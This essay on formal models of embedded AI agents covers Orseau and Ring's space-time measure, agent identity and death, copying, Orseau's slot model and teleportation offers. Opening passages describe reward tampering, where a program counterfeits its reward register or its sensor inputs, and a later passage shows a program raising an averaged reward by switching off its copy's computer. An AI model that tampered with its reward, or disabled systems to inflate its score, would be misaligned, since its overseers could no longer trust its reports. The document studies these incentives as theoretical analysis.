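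The program could also get a 1 into the register less directly. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the program that calculates a reward and tampering with the information that program receives. The delusion box is an example of the second kind. So is a robot that is rewarded for the diamonds it appears to have collected and tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera. The greenhouse program might likewise rewrite the circuit's software or warm only the thermometer. No program can alter the utility function in V, because that function is part of the definition and not an object in the greenhouse. But if the function returns a number stored in the greenhouse, the program can raise its utility by changing that number.

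Everitt and Hutter's model leads to the same conclusion. They include an agent's interference with its reward signal in the environment's state. A utility function over states can therefore return the falsified reward, and an agent with that utility function would have the same preferences as a reinforcement learner.

Hibbard's agent avoids the delusion box because of its utility function, even though it is outside its environment. The forging program is fully embedded and still counterfeits its reward. Embedding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the incentive for self-delusion.

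Embedding makes the better choice, a utility function over the world's history, easier to write down. Hibbard's utility function depends on identifying the right variable in a model that the agent learns later, and he accepts that the initial description may match nothing in that model. In Orseau and Ring's formula, the utility function takes the states that ρ produces as input. This is straightforward in the Game of Life, where the cells are given. For a real greenhouse, someone would have to specify which physical states count as air at the right temperature, and Everitt and Hutter consider the need to write such functions by hand the main drawback of agents that maximise utility over states.

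### Who the agent is and when it dies

Orseau and Ring end their discussion of the framework with questions that they leave open and that, they say, could not be formulated in the standard theory. They ask what part of the whole computation defines the agent's identity, and suggest the initial program π₁, the utility function u and the horizon function γ as possible answers. They also ask where the boundary between an agent and its environment lies, and what it means for an agent to live and die.

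Whether an agent survives a change can depend on which of the three candidates defines its identity. Suppose the program guarding a heart replaces itself with an entirely different program that guards the heart equally well. The replacement makes no difference if u defines the agent, but if π₁ does, it is unclear whether the agent still exists, since none of its original code remains. The eater's cells contain neither u nor γ, however, so if either function defines the agent, its identity may depend on something that exists only in the designer's notes.

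Orseau and Ring expect the boundary between agent and environment to blur or disappear soon after the two begin to interact. For a very small pattern, one can at least study the boundary exhaustively. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* lists how a glider reacts to every possible disturbance from the cells immediately around it. Specifying which of those reactions leave the glider in existence would define its survival. A program that can download new parts and move between machines has far too many possible disturbances to list, but the utility function can score the window without locating the program's boundary.

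In the standard framework, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the probability of death. It proves that a value-maximising agent then behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if rewards are positive and seek it if they are all negative.

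Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop making predictions, and the missing probability may represent ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that this missing probability tends to match the agent's actual chance of dying.

In Orseau and Ring's formula, the window's history can continue after the agent has gone, and the utility function still scores it. If a greenhouse program set a mechanical thermostat correctly and then crashed, the score would still be 1 at every later step. In the heart example, the score falls to 0 when the heart is destroyed only because Orseau and Ring chose a utility function that does this. The phrase "as long as" doesn't settle what the score should be if a glider breaks up the heart and a later collision happens to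 assemble the same pattern in the same cells. A utility function that depends only on the latest state would return to 1, while one that depends on the whole history could stay at 0 because the first heart was destroyed.

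## What the measure says when the pattern is duplicated

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* has no rule for copies. Orseau and Ring never consider an environment that turns one agent into two. In the MIRI interview, Orseau raised duplication as a reason to doubt that an agent is a single entity, but he did not say how to score an agent that has become several.

The formula for V still gives such an agent a definite score without being amended. The arguments and calculations that follow are not from the literature, except where a source is named.

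### Why the value stays defined

In the standard framework, the program that a technician copied overnight has no definite value on Monday until someone specifies which copy's Tuesday counts as its future. In Orseau and Ring's formula, the window can cover both computers. Tuesday is then a single state of the window, in which two machines run the program, and ρ assigns that state a probability like any other. The utility function takes the history up to Tuesday and returns one number. The calculation doesn't require specifying which machine Monday's program has "become".

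The limits on utilities and weights keep V between 0 and 1, whether a history contains one copy, a million copies or none. The existence of a second copy is a fact about the history, like the temperature in the greenhouse.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, an embedded agent has to optimise an environment that is not a function. Copies illustrate why, since two copies produce two actions and receive two percepts, leaving no single channel for either. Orseau and Ring's formula avoids this difficulty because its only outside input is π₁, which the designer supplies once, before any copies exist.

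Leuenberger calculates value from the standpoint of someone in a particular state of mind who cannot tell where in the universe's output that state occurs, so he needs an extra term, a random variable for its position. Orseau and Ring's formula doesn't need this term because it is written from the standpoint of a designer who knows which block of memory the program will go into.

The copies may be unsure where they are, and this can lower their utility. Suppose a program copies itself onto two greenhouse computers that receive identical inputs and each control one heater. The temperature is right if exactly one heater is on, and a fuse blows if both are. A deterministic program switches on both heaters or neither, so it scores 0. If each copy tosses its own coin, the program succeeds half the time and scores 0.5. If the program writes a 1 into the original's memory and a 2 into the copy's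 as it copies itself, and only number 1 switches on its heater, it scores 1. V ranks the three programs correctly without any term for what the copies believe, because their confusion affects the temperature.

The analysis so far takes ρ as given. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that Orseau and Ring require a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, and so shed little light on how an agent could learn about the world that contains it. The objection matters here too, because writing down ρ can require the designer to answer a question of self-location. Suppose two laboratories look the same from the inside but have different surroundings, and in each a designer is about to fill a block of memory. Neither designer knows which laboratory they are in, so ρ must include a probability for each. The formula still has no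 self-location term, and copying the program later does not raise the question again.

### One heart or two

To see how much depends on the utility function, suppose a designer in the Game of Life wants to protect a heart and has two candidate programs. Program A keeps a single heart, which survives each step with probability 0.95. Program B immediately makes a second heart and divides its defences between the two, so each heart survives a step with probability 0.92, independently of the other. Neither program can restore a heart that a glider has destroyed. The probabilities reflect the designer's uncertainty about what surrounds the initial square.

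The utility after t steps has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9^(t−1). The state after one step therefore counts for 0.1, the next for 0.09, the next for 0.081 and so on, and the weights add up to 1. (In the earlier notation, γ₂ is 0.1 and γ₃ is 0.09.)

If a heart survives each step with probability p, it is still there after t steps with probability pᵗ. Its expected weighted survival is a geometric series:

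S(p) = Σ 0.1 × 0.9^(t−1) × pᵗ = 0.1p / (1 − 0.9p)

This gives S(0.95) = 0.095/0.145 = 0.655 for program A's heart and S(0.92) = 0.092/0.172 = 0.535 for each of program B's hearts. What these numbers imply for the choice between A and B depends on the utility function. Here are four that a designer might write down:

- *Any heart* is 1 if at least one heart exists and 0 otherwise.
- *Original heart* is 1 if the heart in the original cells exists and 0 otherwise.
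- *Heart count* is the number of surviving hearts divided by two, which keeps it from exceeding 1.
- *Surviving share* is the number of surviving hearts divided by the number ever made.

Under *any heart*, program B's expected score after t steps is the probability that at least one of its two hearts exists. Each heart exists with probability 0.92ᵗ. Adding the two probabilities double-counts the case where both exist, so the probability of that case, 0.8464ᵗ (0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464), must be subtracted. The value of B is therefore 2·S(0.92) − S(0.8464), or 0.714. Under *original heart*, B's second heart adds nothing. Under *heart count*, A can never score more than a half at any step, and B's expected score after t steps is 0.92ᵗ. Under *surviving share*, the expected score after t steps is 0.95ᵗ for A and 0.92ᵗ for B.

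| Utility function | Value of A (one heart) | Value of B (two hearts) | Better program | Survival probability per step that B's hearts need for B to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Any heart* | 0.655 | 0.714 | B | above 0.90 |
| *Original heart* | 0.655 | 0.535 | A | above 0.95 |
| *Heart count* | 0.328 | 0.535 | B | above 0.83 |
| *Surviving share* | 0.655 | 0.535 | A | above 0.95 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each row measures success differently. Two designers could agree on the rules of the Game of Life, on every probability and on what both programs do, and still choose different programs because one cares about *any heart* and the other about *surviving share*. Observing more gliders would not resolve their disagreement.

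*Any heart* is also the only one of the four for which it matters whether the hearts' survival is correlated. The other three depend only on each heart's own chance of survival, because expected values add whether or not events are independent. If whatever destroys one heart always destroys the other, B's value under *any heart* falls from 0.714 to 0.535 and A becomes the better program. If the designer is unsure whether the two hearts will always perish together or are independent, B is better only if the probability that they perish together is below about 0.33. Correlated failure is a realistic worry for software, since two copies of a program have the same bugs.

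*Original heart* and *surviving share* give identical numbers in the table only because program B's hearts are equally fragile. A designer who cares only about the original could write a third program that uses its second heart as a decoy. If the original then survives each step with probability 0.97 and the decoy with probability 0.8, *original heart* gives this program 0.764, which beats A, whereas *surviving share* gives it 0.525, which does not.

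Dividing by two in *heart count* works because neither program ever has more than two hearts. If a program could make hearts without limit, adding them up would break the rule that utilities lie between 0 and 1. The designer could rescale the count n to n/(n + 1), as with the live cells earlier, so that one heart is worth 1/2 and two are worth 2/3. A then scores 0.328 and B 0.416. B still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 63% to 27%. So a designer who wants to count every copy also has to decide how quickly additional copies lose value.

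### Two reward registers

A designer who wants the program to maximise reward has to make the same kind of decision. Suppose the office program has a third action, *decline*, in addition to *keep* (1 on the old computer, 0 on the new one) and *share* (0.6 on each). *Decline* stops the technician from making the copy and leads to a reward of 0.8 on the old computer. The window covers both computers, the utility function reads their reward registers, and only Tuesday counts.

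| What the utility function returns | *Decline* | *Keep* | *Share* | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old register | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | *keep* |
| The new register, or 0 if there is no copy | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | *share* |
| The sum of the registers, divided by two | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | *share* |
| The average of the registers in use | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | *decline* |

Every action is best according to at least one row. Adding and averaging rank *keep* and *share* in the same order, because both actions result in two registers. They rank *decline* differently, because it changes the number of registers. A designer who has only compared actions that lead to the same number of copies could easily overlook the difference.

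The average is 0.5 for *keep* and 0.6 for *share*, the same values as in the standard framework when the agent was equally likely to receive either computer's percept. One half was a probability in that framework's environment, but here it is the weight the designer gives to each register. ρ already determines what both registers will contain, so the disagreement about whose Tuesday counts is now about the utility function rather than the description of the world.

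Averaging over only the registers in use also lets a program raise the average by switching off the other computer. After *keep*, the registers contain 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. If the program on the old computer switched off the new one before the utility function read the registers, the average would rise to 1. The designer could prevent this by averaging over every register that was ever in use and counting a switched-off computer as 0, much as *surviving share* counts every heart ever made.

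When only one register is in use, the old register and the average are the same number, and the sum divided by two is half that number, so all three rank actions the same way. A designer could therefore watch the program earn rewards on a single computer for years without learning which of the three they should have specified.

A comment on the online essay *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist that is about to be copied. Like AIXI, it values only what it perceives. One of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist would like that copy to choose the 2 units, presumably because it could turn out to be either of them. But the copy will be an egoist too, so it will take the 1 unit. The comment concludes that the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

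Orseau and Ring's measure ranks the choices the same way before and after the copying, because the utility function does not change. If the utility function adds the two registers, an initial program whose copy gives up its own unit scores higher than one whose copy keeps it, since the total is 2 instead of 1. If it reads only the register of the copy that makes the choice, the ranking is reversed. The egoist's problem therefore arises for a program that follows the instruction "maximise the register on the machine I am running on", which refers to one register before the copying and two afterwards. The measure can score such a program, but it does not use the program's own instruction to do so.

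### What the utility function has to settle

Soares describes a box of ten prizes that is designed to give each agent only one. He uses it to make a point about agents that overheat when they think too hard, but the example also applies to copied agents. An agent might try to get a second prize by copying itself. Whether the box dispenses one depends on its mechanism for recognising agents, which ρ describes. Whether the second prize improves the original program's score depends on u.

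In the examples so far, choosing a single utility function meant making several decisions at once. A designer can get one right and another wrong, so it helps to consider them separately.

One decision is which later patterns count as the agent. *Original heart* fails to track a heart that drifts. A designer could instead follow the heart from step to step, but then a heart that splits in two has two equally good continuations. The decision is even harder for programs, because a program may leave behind a paused copy, a compressed backup on a disk, a version translated for another processor and a successor that it wrote from scratch.

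Soares shows that even a simple target can be hard to find in an agent's model of the world. He imagines scoring agents by how much diamond they create, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Duplicates pose no problem for this goal, because nobody needs to know which diamond is the original. But if the agent's model is based on quantum mechanics, someone still has to identify the atoms in it, and Soares warns that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. A running program is less precisely defined than diamond, so finding all its continuations in such a model is likely to be harder.

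The designer must separately decide how to combine the outcomes of these patterns. *Any heart* is satisfied if a single heart survives, *heart count* adds the outcomes and *surviving share* averages them. A stricter designer might want every heart ever made to be intact, which gives program A a score of 0.655 and program B 0.355. All four designers can agree on which patterns are hearts. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, studies a similar disagreement in puzzles where a coin toss determines whether there will be one copy of a person or two. He finds that people who want to maximise everyone's total wellbeing make different decisions in the same situation from people who want to maximise the average. Orseau later made averaging over copies a formal rule, but nothing in the 2012 formula favours it.

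The designer must also decide whether a pattern counts if it merely resembles the agent. Suppose the heart is a plain square of four live cells. Such squares often form by themselves when the Game of Life starts from randomly filled cells. If the agent's surroundings are random and unlimited, a square almost certainly exists somewhere at every step. *Any heart* then gives program A, program B and an empty initial square the same score of 1, so V is still well defined but no longer measures anything about the programs.

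A larger and more intricate heart would make accidents rarer. The designer could also require that a heart be descended from the original. A utility function that depends only on the latest state cannot impose this requirement, because a copy and a lookalike have the same arrangement of cells. One that depends on the whole history can take into account whether the agent was near the new heart when it formed. But saying that the agent made the second heart means, at least roughly, that the heart would not have been there without the agent, and a single history does not show what would have happened without the agent. To determine that, the utility function would have to contain the rules of the Game of Life and rerun the history with the agent removed. Orseau and Ring allow this, since u can be any function of the history. For a program on the internet, though, the utility function would have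 to contain a working model of the internet.

Simplicity may not narrow the options much. Leuenberger argues that a utility function able to single out one agent must contain information about that agent, which makes it more complex than one that treats all agents alike, so Occam's razor favours the more even-handed function. This would count against *original heart*, which has to specify certain cells. But the difference may be small, because the designer already had to specify those cells to say where π₁ goes. *Any heart*, *heart count* and *surviving share* mention no location, yet they still differ on whether to make a second heart.

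It is also unclear why Occam's razor should apply to utility functions. In Legg and Hutter's measure, simplicity is a guide to what the world is probably like. A designer can want the original heart protected, and not care about duplicates, without being wrong about the world.

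## Orseau's slot model: several definitions of a copied agent's future

Orseau and Ring's formula can score a copied agent under any utility function, but it assumes so little that few general conclusions about copied agents follow from it. In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, Orseau (2014) narrowed the model enough to prove theorems about it. The environment can copy and delete agents, which makes the framework more general than the standard theory, but it can do nothing else to them, so the framework is less general than space-time embedding. The framework restores actions, percepts and rewards, and the question of whose outcomes matter becomes which percepts a copied agent should count as its own future.

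### One step of the protocol

A slot is a numbered place that holds at most one agent. Orseau suggests thinking of slots as robot bodies or computers. Each slot has a memory for the agent's program and data, and an idealised computer runs whatever program is there. This computer has no limits, so an agent may be uncomputable, as AIXI is. The number of occupied slots is finite at the start and stays finite. Each time step has three stages:

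1. The agent in every occupied slot produces an action and new contents for its own memory.
2. The environment receives all the actions, labelled with their slot numbers. For each occupied slot, it determines which slots will receive a copy of that slot's contents, and it makes all the copies at once.
3. The environment sends a percept, which includes a reward, to every slot that is now occupied.

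An agent in slot 1 stays there only if the environment copies slot 1 to itself. If the environment copies slot 1 only to slot 4, the agent moves to slot 4. If it copies slot 1 to both slots, there are two agents, and if it copies slot 1 to no slot, the agent is gone. No slot can receive contents from more than one slot, so agents never merge. Every agent therefore has a single chain of past slots, even if it is later copied to several, and its history consists of the actions and percepts along that chain.

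Agents do not learn their slot numbers unless a percept reveals them, and they cannot see the copying or the other agents' actions. The environment can move the slots' contents around but cannot read their memories. It therefore cannot penalise an agent for being a particular program, as Orseau and Ring's environment could, and it cannot corrupt half of an agent's code. The slot model makes an agent's location and existence part of the environment, but not its thinking.

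### Why the copies may not interact

Two further assumptions make the agents' values easier to define. Each agent's memory contains only its history and a fixed policy, and what the environment does to an agent depends only on that agent's history, its latest action and the slot numbers involved.

This rules out some of the earlier examples. Two greenhouse computers cannot blow a fuse by both switching on their heaters, and the program on the old office computer cannot switch off the new one. Copies can still have different experiences, because the environment may respond differently to the same action in slot 1 and slot 2. Orseau points out that their worlds are not independent, because they share a beginning and a single program generates them all. The more the worlds differ, the longer that program has to be.

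Orseau bans interaction to avoid the grain of truth problem, which was then unsolved. An agent that learns by updating probabilities can learn to predict another agent only if it initially gave that agent's actual policy some probability, called a "grain of truth". The problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which policies in the set other agents follow.

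*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step, or until its opponent defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a policy of the same kind, so both agents have a grain of truth. If they also consider it possible that the other will repeat its opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider possible.

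Copies of a very capable agent are hard for each other to predict because they are equally powerful. AIXI's hypotheses, for example, cannot include a world that contains a second AIXI. Orseau bans interaction between agents, so no agent needs to predict what another will do.

Leike and colleagues solved the problem two years after Orseau's paper. Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle. Such a program could query the oracle for its own more likely output and then produce the other one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. Leike and colleagues use it to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the relevant best responses. Meulemans and colleagues build on the same device for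 their self-predicting agents. A slot model with interacting copies may therefore be more feasible now than in 2014. It would still need a rule for whose rewards a copied agent should count, because predicting other agents does not settle that.

### Which percepts belong to the agent's future

In the standard theory, the best agent for a known environment maximises its expected future reward. Hutter calls this agent AIMU, and it differs from AIXI only in already knowing its environment. Orseau wanted to define AIMU for slots but found no single obvious way to do it. He lists many definitions of an agent's future percepts and considers all of them valid. The table groups them by what they track, though Orseau does not group them this way.

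| What the definition tracks | Percepts that count as the agent's future |
|---|---|
| Place | Those in slot 1; those in the agent's current slot; those in the slot whose number is the t-th prime at step t |
| Descent | Those of the agent's first copy; those of all its copies, perhaps with weights; those of all agents that share an ancestor with it |
| Memory | Those of all agents with exactly the same history, related or not; those of all agents with a certain pattern in memory |
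| Behaviour | Those of all agents that have at some point output the actions 11011 |
| Outcome | Those of whichever copies receive the lowest reward |

Some of these definitions are deliberately absurd. Nobody would build an agent that cares about prime-numbered slots, but the mathematics allows it. As with the reward registers, most of the definitions agree as long as there is only one agent and it stays in slot 1.

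Unlike AIMU, AIXI is not defined in terms of a particular environment, so Orseau can put it in a slot unchanged. It then predicts its next percept from its history, as usual, without any concept of slots or copies.

He then defines three versions of AIMU, one copy-centred and two slot-centred. For all three, he assumes that the first agent starts alone in slot 1. He weights future rewards with a single number γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. If no reward exceeds 1, one stream of rewards can total at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

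### Estimating the current slot

Copies that have received identical percepts face the question of self-location, and the slot they are in may affect what their actions achieve. An agent with history h therefore estimates the probability that it is in slot i:

P(i | h) = Pr(slot i holds an agent with history h) / Σⱼ Pr(slot j holds an agent with history h)

In a deterministic environment, each probability on the right is 0 or 1, so the formula divides the agent's belief equally among all slots that contain its history. For example, if three slots contain its history, each gets one third.

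The formula is more controversial when copying depends on chance. Suppose the environment tosses a coin overnight. If it lands heads, the agent stays in slot 1, and if it lands tails, the environment copies the agent to slots 1 and 2. Every agent receives the same percept in the morning. Slot 1 certainly holds an agent with this history, and slot 2 does with probability 1/2, so P(1 | h) is 1/1.5, or two thirds, and P(2 | h) is one third. One could instead keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the two copies, which would give slot 2 only a quarter.

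This disagreement is familiar in philosophy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call the rule that leads to one third "generalised thirding". Under this rule, the probability of being in a position is proportional to the expected number of agents there. Orseau's ratio has the same form, though neither paper makes the comparison. Orseau does not argue for his ratio over the alternative, so anyone who rejects thirding has a reason to reject part of his value functions.

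### The copy-centred agent

The copy-centred agent counts the percepts of all its direct copies. Its value for action a after history h is

V_copy(h, a) = Σᵢ P(i | h) Σⱼ w(i→j) Σₒ μ(i→j, o | h, a, i) · [r(o) + γ V_copy(h⁺)]

The first sum runs over the slots the agent may be in now, the second over the slots that may receive a copy, and the third over the percepts that copy may receive. The factor μ(i→j, o | h, a, i) is the probability that the environment copies slot i to slot j and sends the percept o there. As before, h⁺ is the history with the new action and percept added, and V_copy(h⁺) is the value of the agent's next action. The weight w(i→j) is the probability of a copy from i to j, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all destination slots j. In a deterministic environment, each of an agent's n copies has a weight of 1/n.

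The agent averages over its copies because a simple sum might be infinite. Suppose that every agent becomes two at each step, every copy always receives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. If the agent added its copies' rewards, successive steps would contribute 2, 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, 8 × 0.81 = 6.48 and so on, growing without limit. Any two actions that led to such growth would have infinite value, so the agent could not compare them. With averaging, the contributions are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. Orseau says that some weighting is necessary and that he chose equal weights arbitrarily.

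An agent can add up its copies' rewards if copying is slow enough. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) studies processes in which each entity can produce several others that do not interact, and all their costs add up. In one example, a high-priority computing task takes 0.1 hours and has a 30% chance of being interrupted by two more such tasks. Its expected total time x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.3 × 2x, so x is 0.25 hours. If the chance of interruption is 50% or more, the expected time is infinite. By the same reasoning, an agent that added its copies' rewards would need the average number of copies per step, multiplied by γ, to stay below 1. If γ is 0.9, the average must stay below about 1.11.

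Averaging at each step also differs from averaging over everyone who exists at the end, a consequence that Orseau does not discuss. Suppose the environment first copies an agent to slots 1 and 2, then leaves the first copy alone and turns the second into three, in slots 2, 3 and 4. If the agents' percepts differ from the beginning, slot 1 keeps a weight of one half and the other three slots get a sixth each. But if all percepts so far have been the same, the four agents share one history, and the slot estimate gives each slot a quarter from then on. Before any copying, a later reward of 1 in slot 1 alone is therefore worth twice as much if the percepts differ from the beginning.

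The formula also gives an odd result when the environment moves an agent at random. Suppose the environment tosses a coin to decide whether to move the agent to slot 1 or slot 2. Each slot has a weight of one half and a probability of one half, so together they contribute only 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 of the value, although exactly one agent is certain to survive. Copying the agent to both slots for certain would contribute the full value. This looks like an oversight, because Orseau aims to weight all the copies at the next step equally. A better formula might divide by the number of copies the environment actually makes and then take the expectation. The two formulas agree in deterministic environments.

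For some tasks, a designer would want to count only the reward of the most successful copy, rather than the sum or average across copies. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that does this while adding up the costs of all its copies. Its starting point is wireless networks in which a device sends several copies of a message because only one has to arrive. In one test, each copy can choose a stable option, with an average reward of 10 and little variation, or a noisy one, with an average of 5 and a lot of variation. The better of two stable results averages 11 and the better of two noisy ones 22, so the agent should send both copies to the noisy option, even though it is worse for a single agent. A copy-centred agent would value the stable pair at 10 and the noisy pair at 5.

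Orseau interprets the copy-centred agent in two ways. The agent may care equally about all its direct copies, in which case the weights express a preference. Or it may predict that it will become one of them, without knowing which, in which case the weights express a belief. The formula is the same for both, so the right interpretation cannot be determined from the agent's behaviour.

### The static slot-centred agent

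The static slot-centred agent counts only the percepts in one slot, i, which the designer chooses in advance:

V_static(h, a) = Σₒ μ(i→i, o | h, a, i) · [r(o) + γ V_static(h⁺)]

Orseau compares the slot to a bank account. The agent cares only about maximising the balance of this account. Its copies all care about the same account, wherever they are.

The probability in the formula also assumes that the agent has always been in slot i. If the environment moves the agent to another slot and later brings it back, the rewards after its return do not count. To include them, the agent would have to consider what other agents might do in its slot while it was away, which would bring back the problem of interaction.

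This agent never estimates its slot. It calculates what would happen if it were in slot i, the slot it cares about, and acts accordingly. If it cares about slot 1, a copy in slot 2 that cannot tell where it is behaves as though it were in slot 1. If the copy's percepts show that it is in slot 2, the formula gives every action a value of 0, because the copy still cares about slot 1 but cannot affect what happens there.

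### The dynamic slot-centred agent

The dynamic slot-centred agent cares about whichever slot it is in now. It has to estimate this slot, so its value is an average:

V_dynamic(h, a) = Σᵢ P(i | h) · Dᵢ(h, a)

Here Dᵢ(h, a) is the value of the action for slot i alone:

Dᵢ(h, a) = Σₒ μ(i→i, o | h, a, i) · [r(o) + γ Dᵢ(h⁺, a⁺)]

The action a⁺ is the one that the agent will take next. The next agent will choose it to maximise V_dynamic(h⁺, ·), using its own estimate of where it is, so a⁺ is not necessarily the best action for slot i. The next agent's estimate may be less certain than the current one.

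A variant of the office example, which is not in the paper, illustrates the difference. On Monday, the program knows that it is on the old computer, slot 1, and that its overnight copy will be on the new one, slot 2. On Tuesday morning, both computers show the same screen and deliver a reward of 0.5. Each copy then presses button A or button B. A gives a reward of 1 on the old computer and 0 on the new one, and B gives 0.6 on either. No later rewards count, and γ is 0.9.

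Monday's program cares only about the old computer, so it would prefer that its successor there press A. But on Tuesday the copy on the old computer will not know which slot it is in, so it will give each a probability of one half, value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, and press B. A note in memory would not help, because the technician would copy the note too. Monday's program should therefore expect 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04, not the 1.4 it would get if its successor pressed A.

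Suppose the program can also ask on Monday for each computer to display its number on Tuesday, but asking lowers the first reward from 0.5 to 0.3. If it asks, each copy would know which slot it is in and press the better button for that slot.

| Agent on Monday | Button on Tuesday without numbers | Value without numbers | Value with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | B | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Static, slot 1 | A | 1.40 | 1.20 |
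| Dynamic | B | 1.04 | 1.20 |

Only the dynamic agent pays for the numbers. The static agent doesn't, because its copies would press A with or without them. The copy-centred agent would benefit slightly, because the numbers would let its copies press different buttons, but not enough to justify the cost. If the dynamic agent wrongly assumed that its successor would press A, it would refuse the numbers and receive 1.04 instead of 1.2.

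Orseau calls this requirement time consistency. An agent's prediction of what it will do in a future situation must match what it does if that situation arises. The requirement also affects the copy-centred formula, in which the current agent may know its slot but must not assume that its successors will know theirs.

He takes the idea from Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), a paper about agents whose weighting of future rewards changes as they age. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks only two steps ahead, and the reward for stopping rises slightly with each step it waits. At every step the agent plans to wait once more and then stop, so it never stops and never receives a reward.

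Lattimore and Hutter define time consistency more strictly than Orseau does. They call an agent consistent only if its best plan at one time remains its best plan later. The dynamic agent fails this test because on Monday it wants its successor to press A, but on Tuesday the successor prefers B. It satisfies only the weaker condition of predicting the change correctly.

This is closer to what Lattimore and Hutter recommend for an agent that knows its preferences will change, which is to treat its future selves as other players in a game. In their example, an agent can take a reward now that it values at 8, or wait for a sequence of rewards that it values at 9. If it waits, however, its later self will choose a different sequence, which the present agent values at only 5, so it should take the 8. Such an agent chooses the best action given its future selves' preferences, but it may still get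 less than it would if they shared its own, as the dynamic agent does when it buys the numbers.

### An environment that doubles every agent

All three definitions assume a known environment. For learning agents, Orseau replaces it with a mixture of all computable environments in which copies do not interact, weighted by description length as in AIXI. One especially simple environment in this mixture starts with one agent in slot 1. At step t, it copies the agent in each slot i to slot i and to slot 2^(t−1) + i. The copy in slot i receives percept 0 and the other receives percept 1, whatever action the agent took.

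After three steps there are eight agents:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts so far | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |

Every sequence of three percepts occurs exactly once. Orseau proves that, as a result, every deterministic single-agent environment with these two percepts has exactly one matching slot at each step. A slot matches if its agent has received exactly the percepts that the environment would have returned for the same actions.

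The proof is by induction. Before the first step, the only agent has an empty history, which matches every environment. Suppose that after some number of steps, exactly one slot matches a given deterministic environment q. When the agent in that slot takes its next action, q would respond with either 0 or 1. The doubling environment sends 0 to one copy of this agent and 1 to the other, so exactly one copy still matches. No other slot can start to match, because its history already contains a percept that q would not have returned.

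The theorem holds only if the environment makes the copies before it sends the percept, because otherwise both copies would have the same history.

Orseau calls this environment universal because it simulates all the others in parallel. After enough steps, for instance, some agent's history will look like a series of chess games. "Simulates" is used loosely here, since the environment contains no rules of chess and the games appear only because it produces every possible history. At the next step it splits the chess player too, and unless both percepts are legal in the game, one of the two copies sees the game break down.

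An environment that sends one agent the results of fair coin tosses also allows every sequence, but any particular sequence of 20 percepts has only about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. In the doubling environment, some agent is certain to receive that sequence. A learner that checks only whether its history occurs somewhere can therefore never find evidence against the doubling environment. Orseau concludes that this environment keeps a constant probability of being the true one, which he says raises questions about what anyone can know about the world.

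The possibility does not affect what a learner should do, because the percepts are the same for every action. Orseau notes that this would change if the action determined which copy received which percept. Suppose the percept is also the reward, and action 1 sends 1 to the copy in the original slot and 0 to the other, while action 0 does the reverse. A copy-centred agent would still be indifferent, because its two copies receive an average of 0.5 either way. A slot-centred agent that knew its slot would always choose action 1.

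## What copy-centred and slot-centred agents do when offered teleportation

Orseau's copy-centred and slot-centred agents count different percepts as their own future, so there should be offers that one accepts and the other refuses. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), Orseau's companion to the slot paper, describes two such offers. Both involve a form of teleportation, an idea he takes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's story, a machine scans a person, destroys the body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, and philosophers disagree about whether the traveller survives.

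Orseau asks the more easily formalized question of whether a rational agent would use the machine if doing so earned it a reward. Nobody can teleport a human, but a technician can teleport software with ordinary technology, either by cutting a running program from one computer and pasting it into another, or by pasting a copy first and deleting the original later. Orseau devotes one experiment to each procedure.

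### Moving to another slot

In the first experiment, the agent starts in slot 1 and chooses at every step whether to stay or teleport. If it stays, it receives a reward of R′ ≥ 0. If it teleports, the environment moves it to the next slot and gives it a reward of R > 0 there. Suppose for now that the agent knows all this.

For the copy-centred agent, the two actions have these values:

Stay: R′ + γV

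Teleport: R + γV

V, the value of the next choice, is the same in both lines because the offer is the same in every slot and there is only ever one agent, which has the full weight. The copy-centred agent therefore teleports if R is greater than R′ and stays if R′ is greater.

For a slot-centred agent, R arrives in a slot that doesn't count, so teleporting is worth 0 however large R is. Staying is worth at least R′, so both the static and the dynamic agent stay whenever R′ is positive. For example, both would take 0.001 here over 1 in the next slot.

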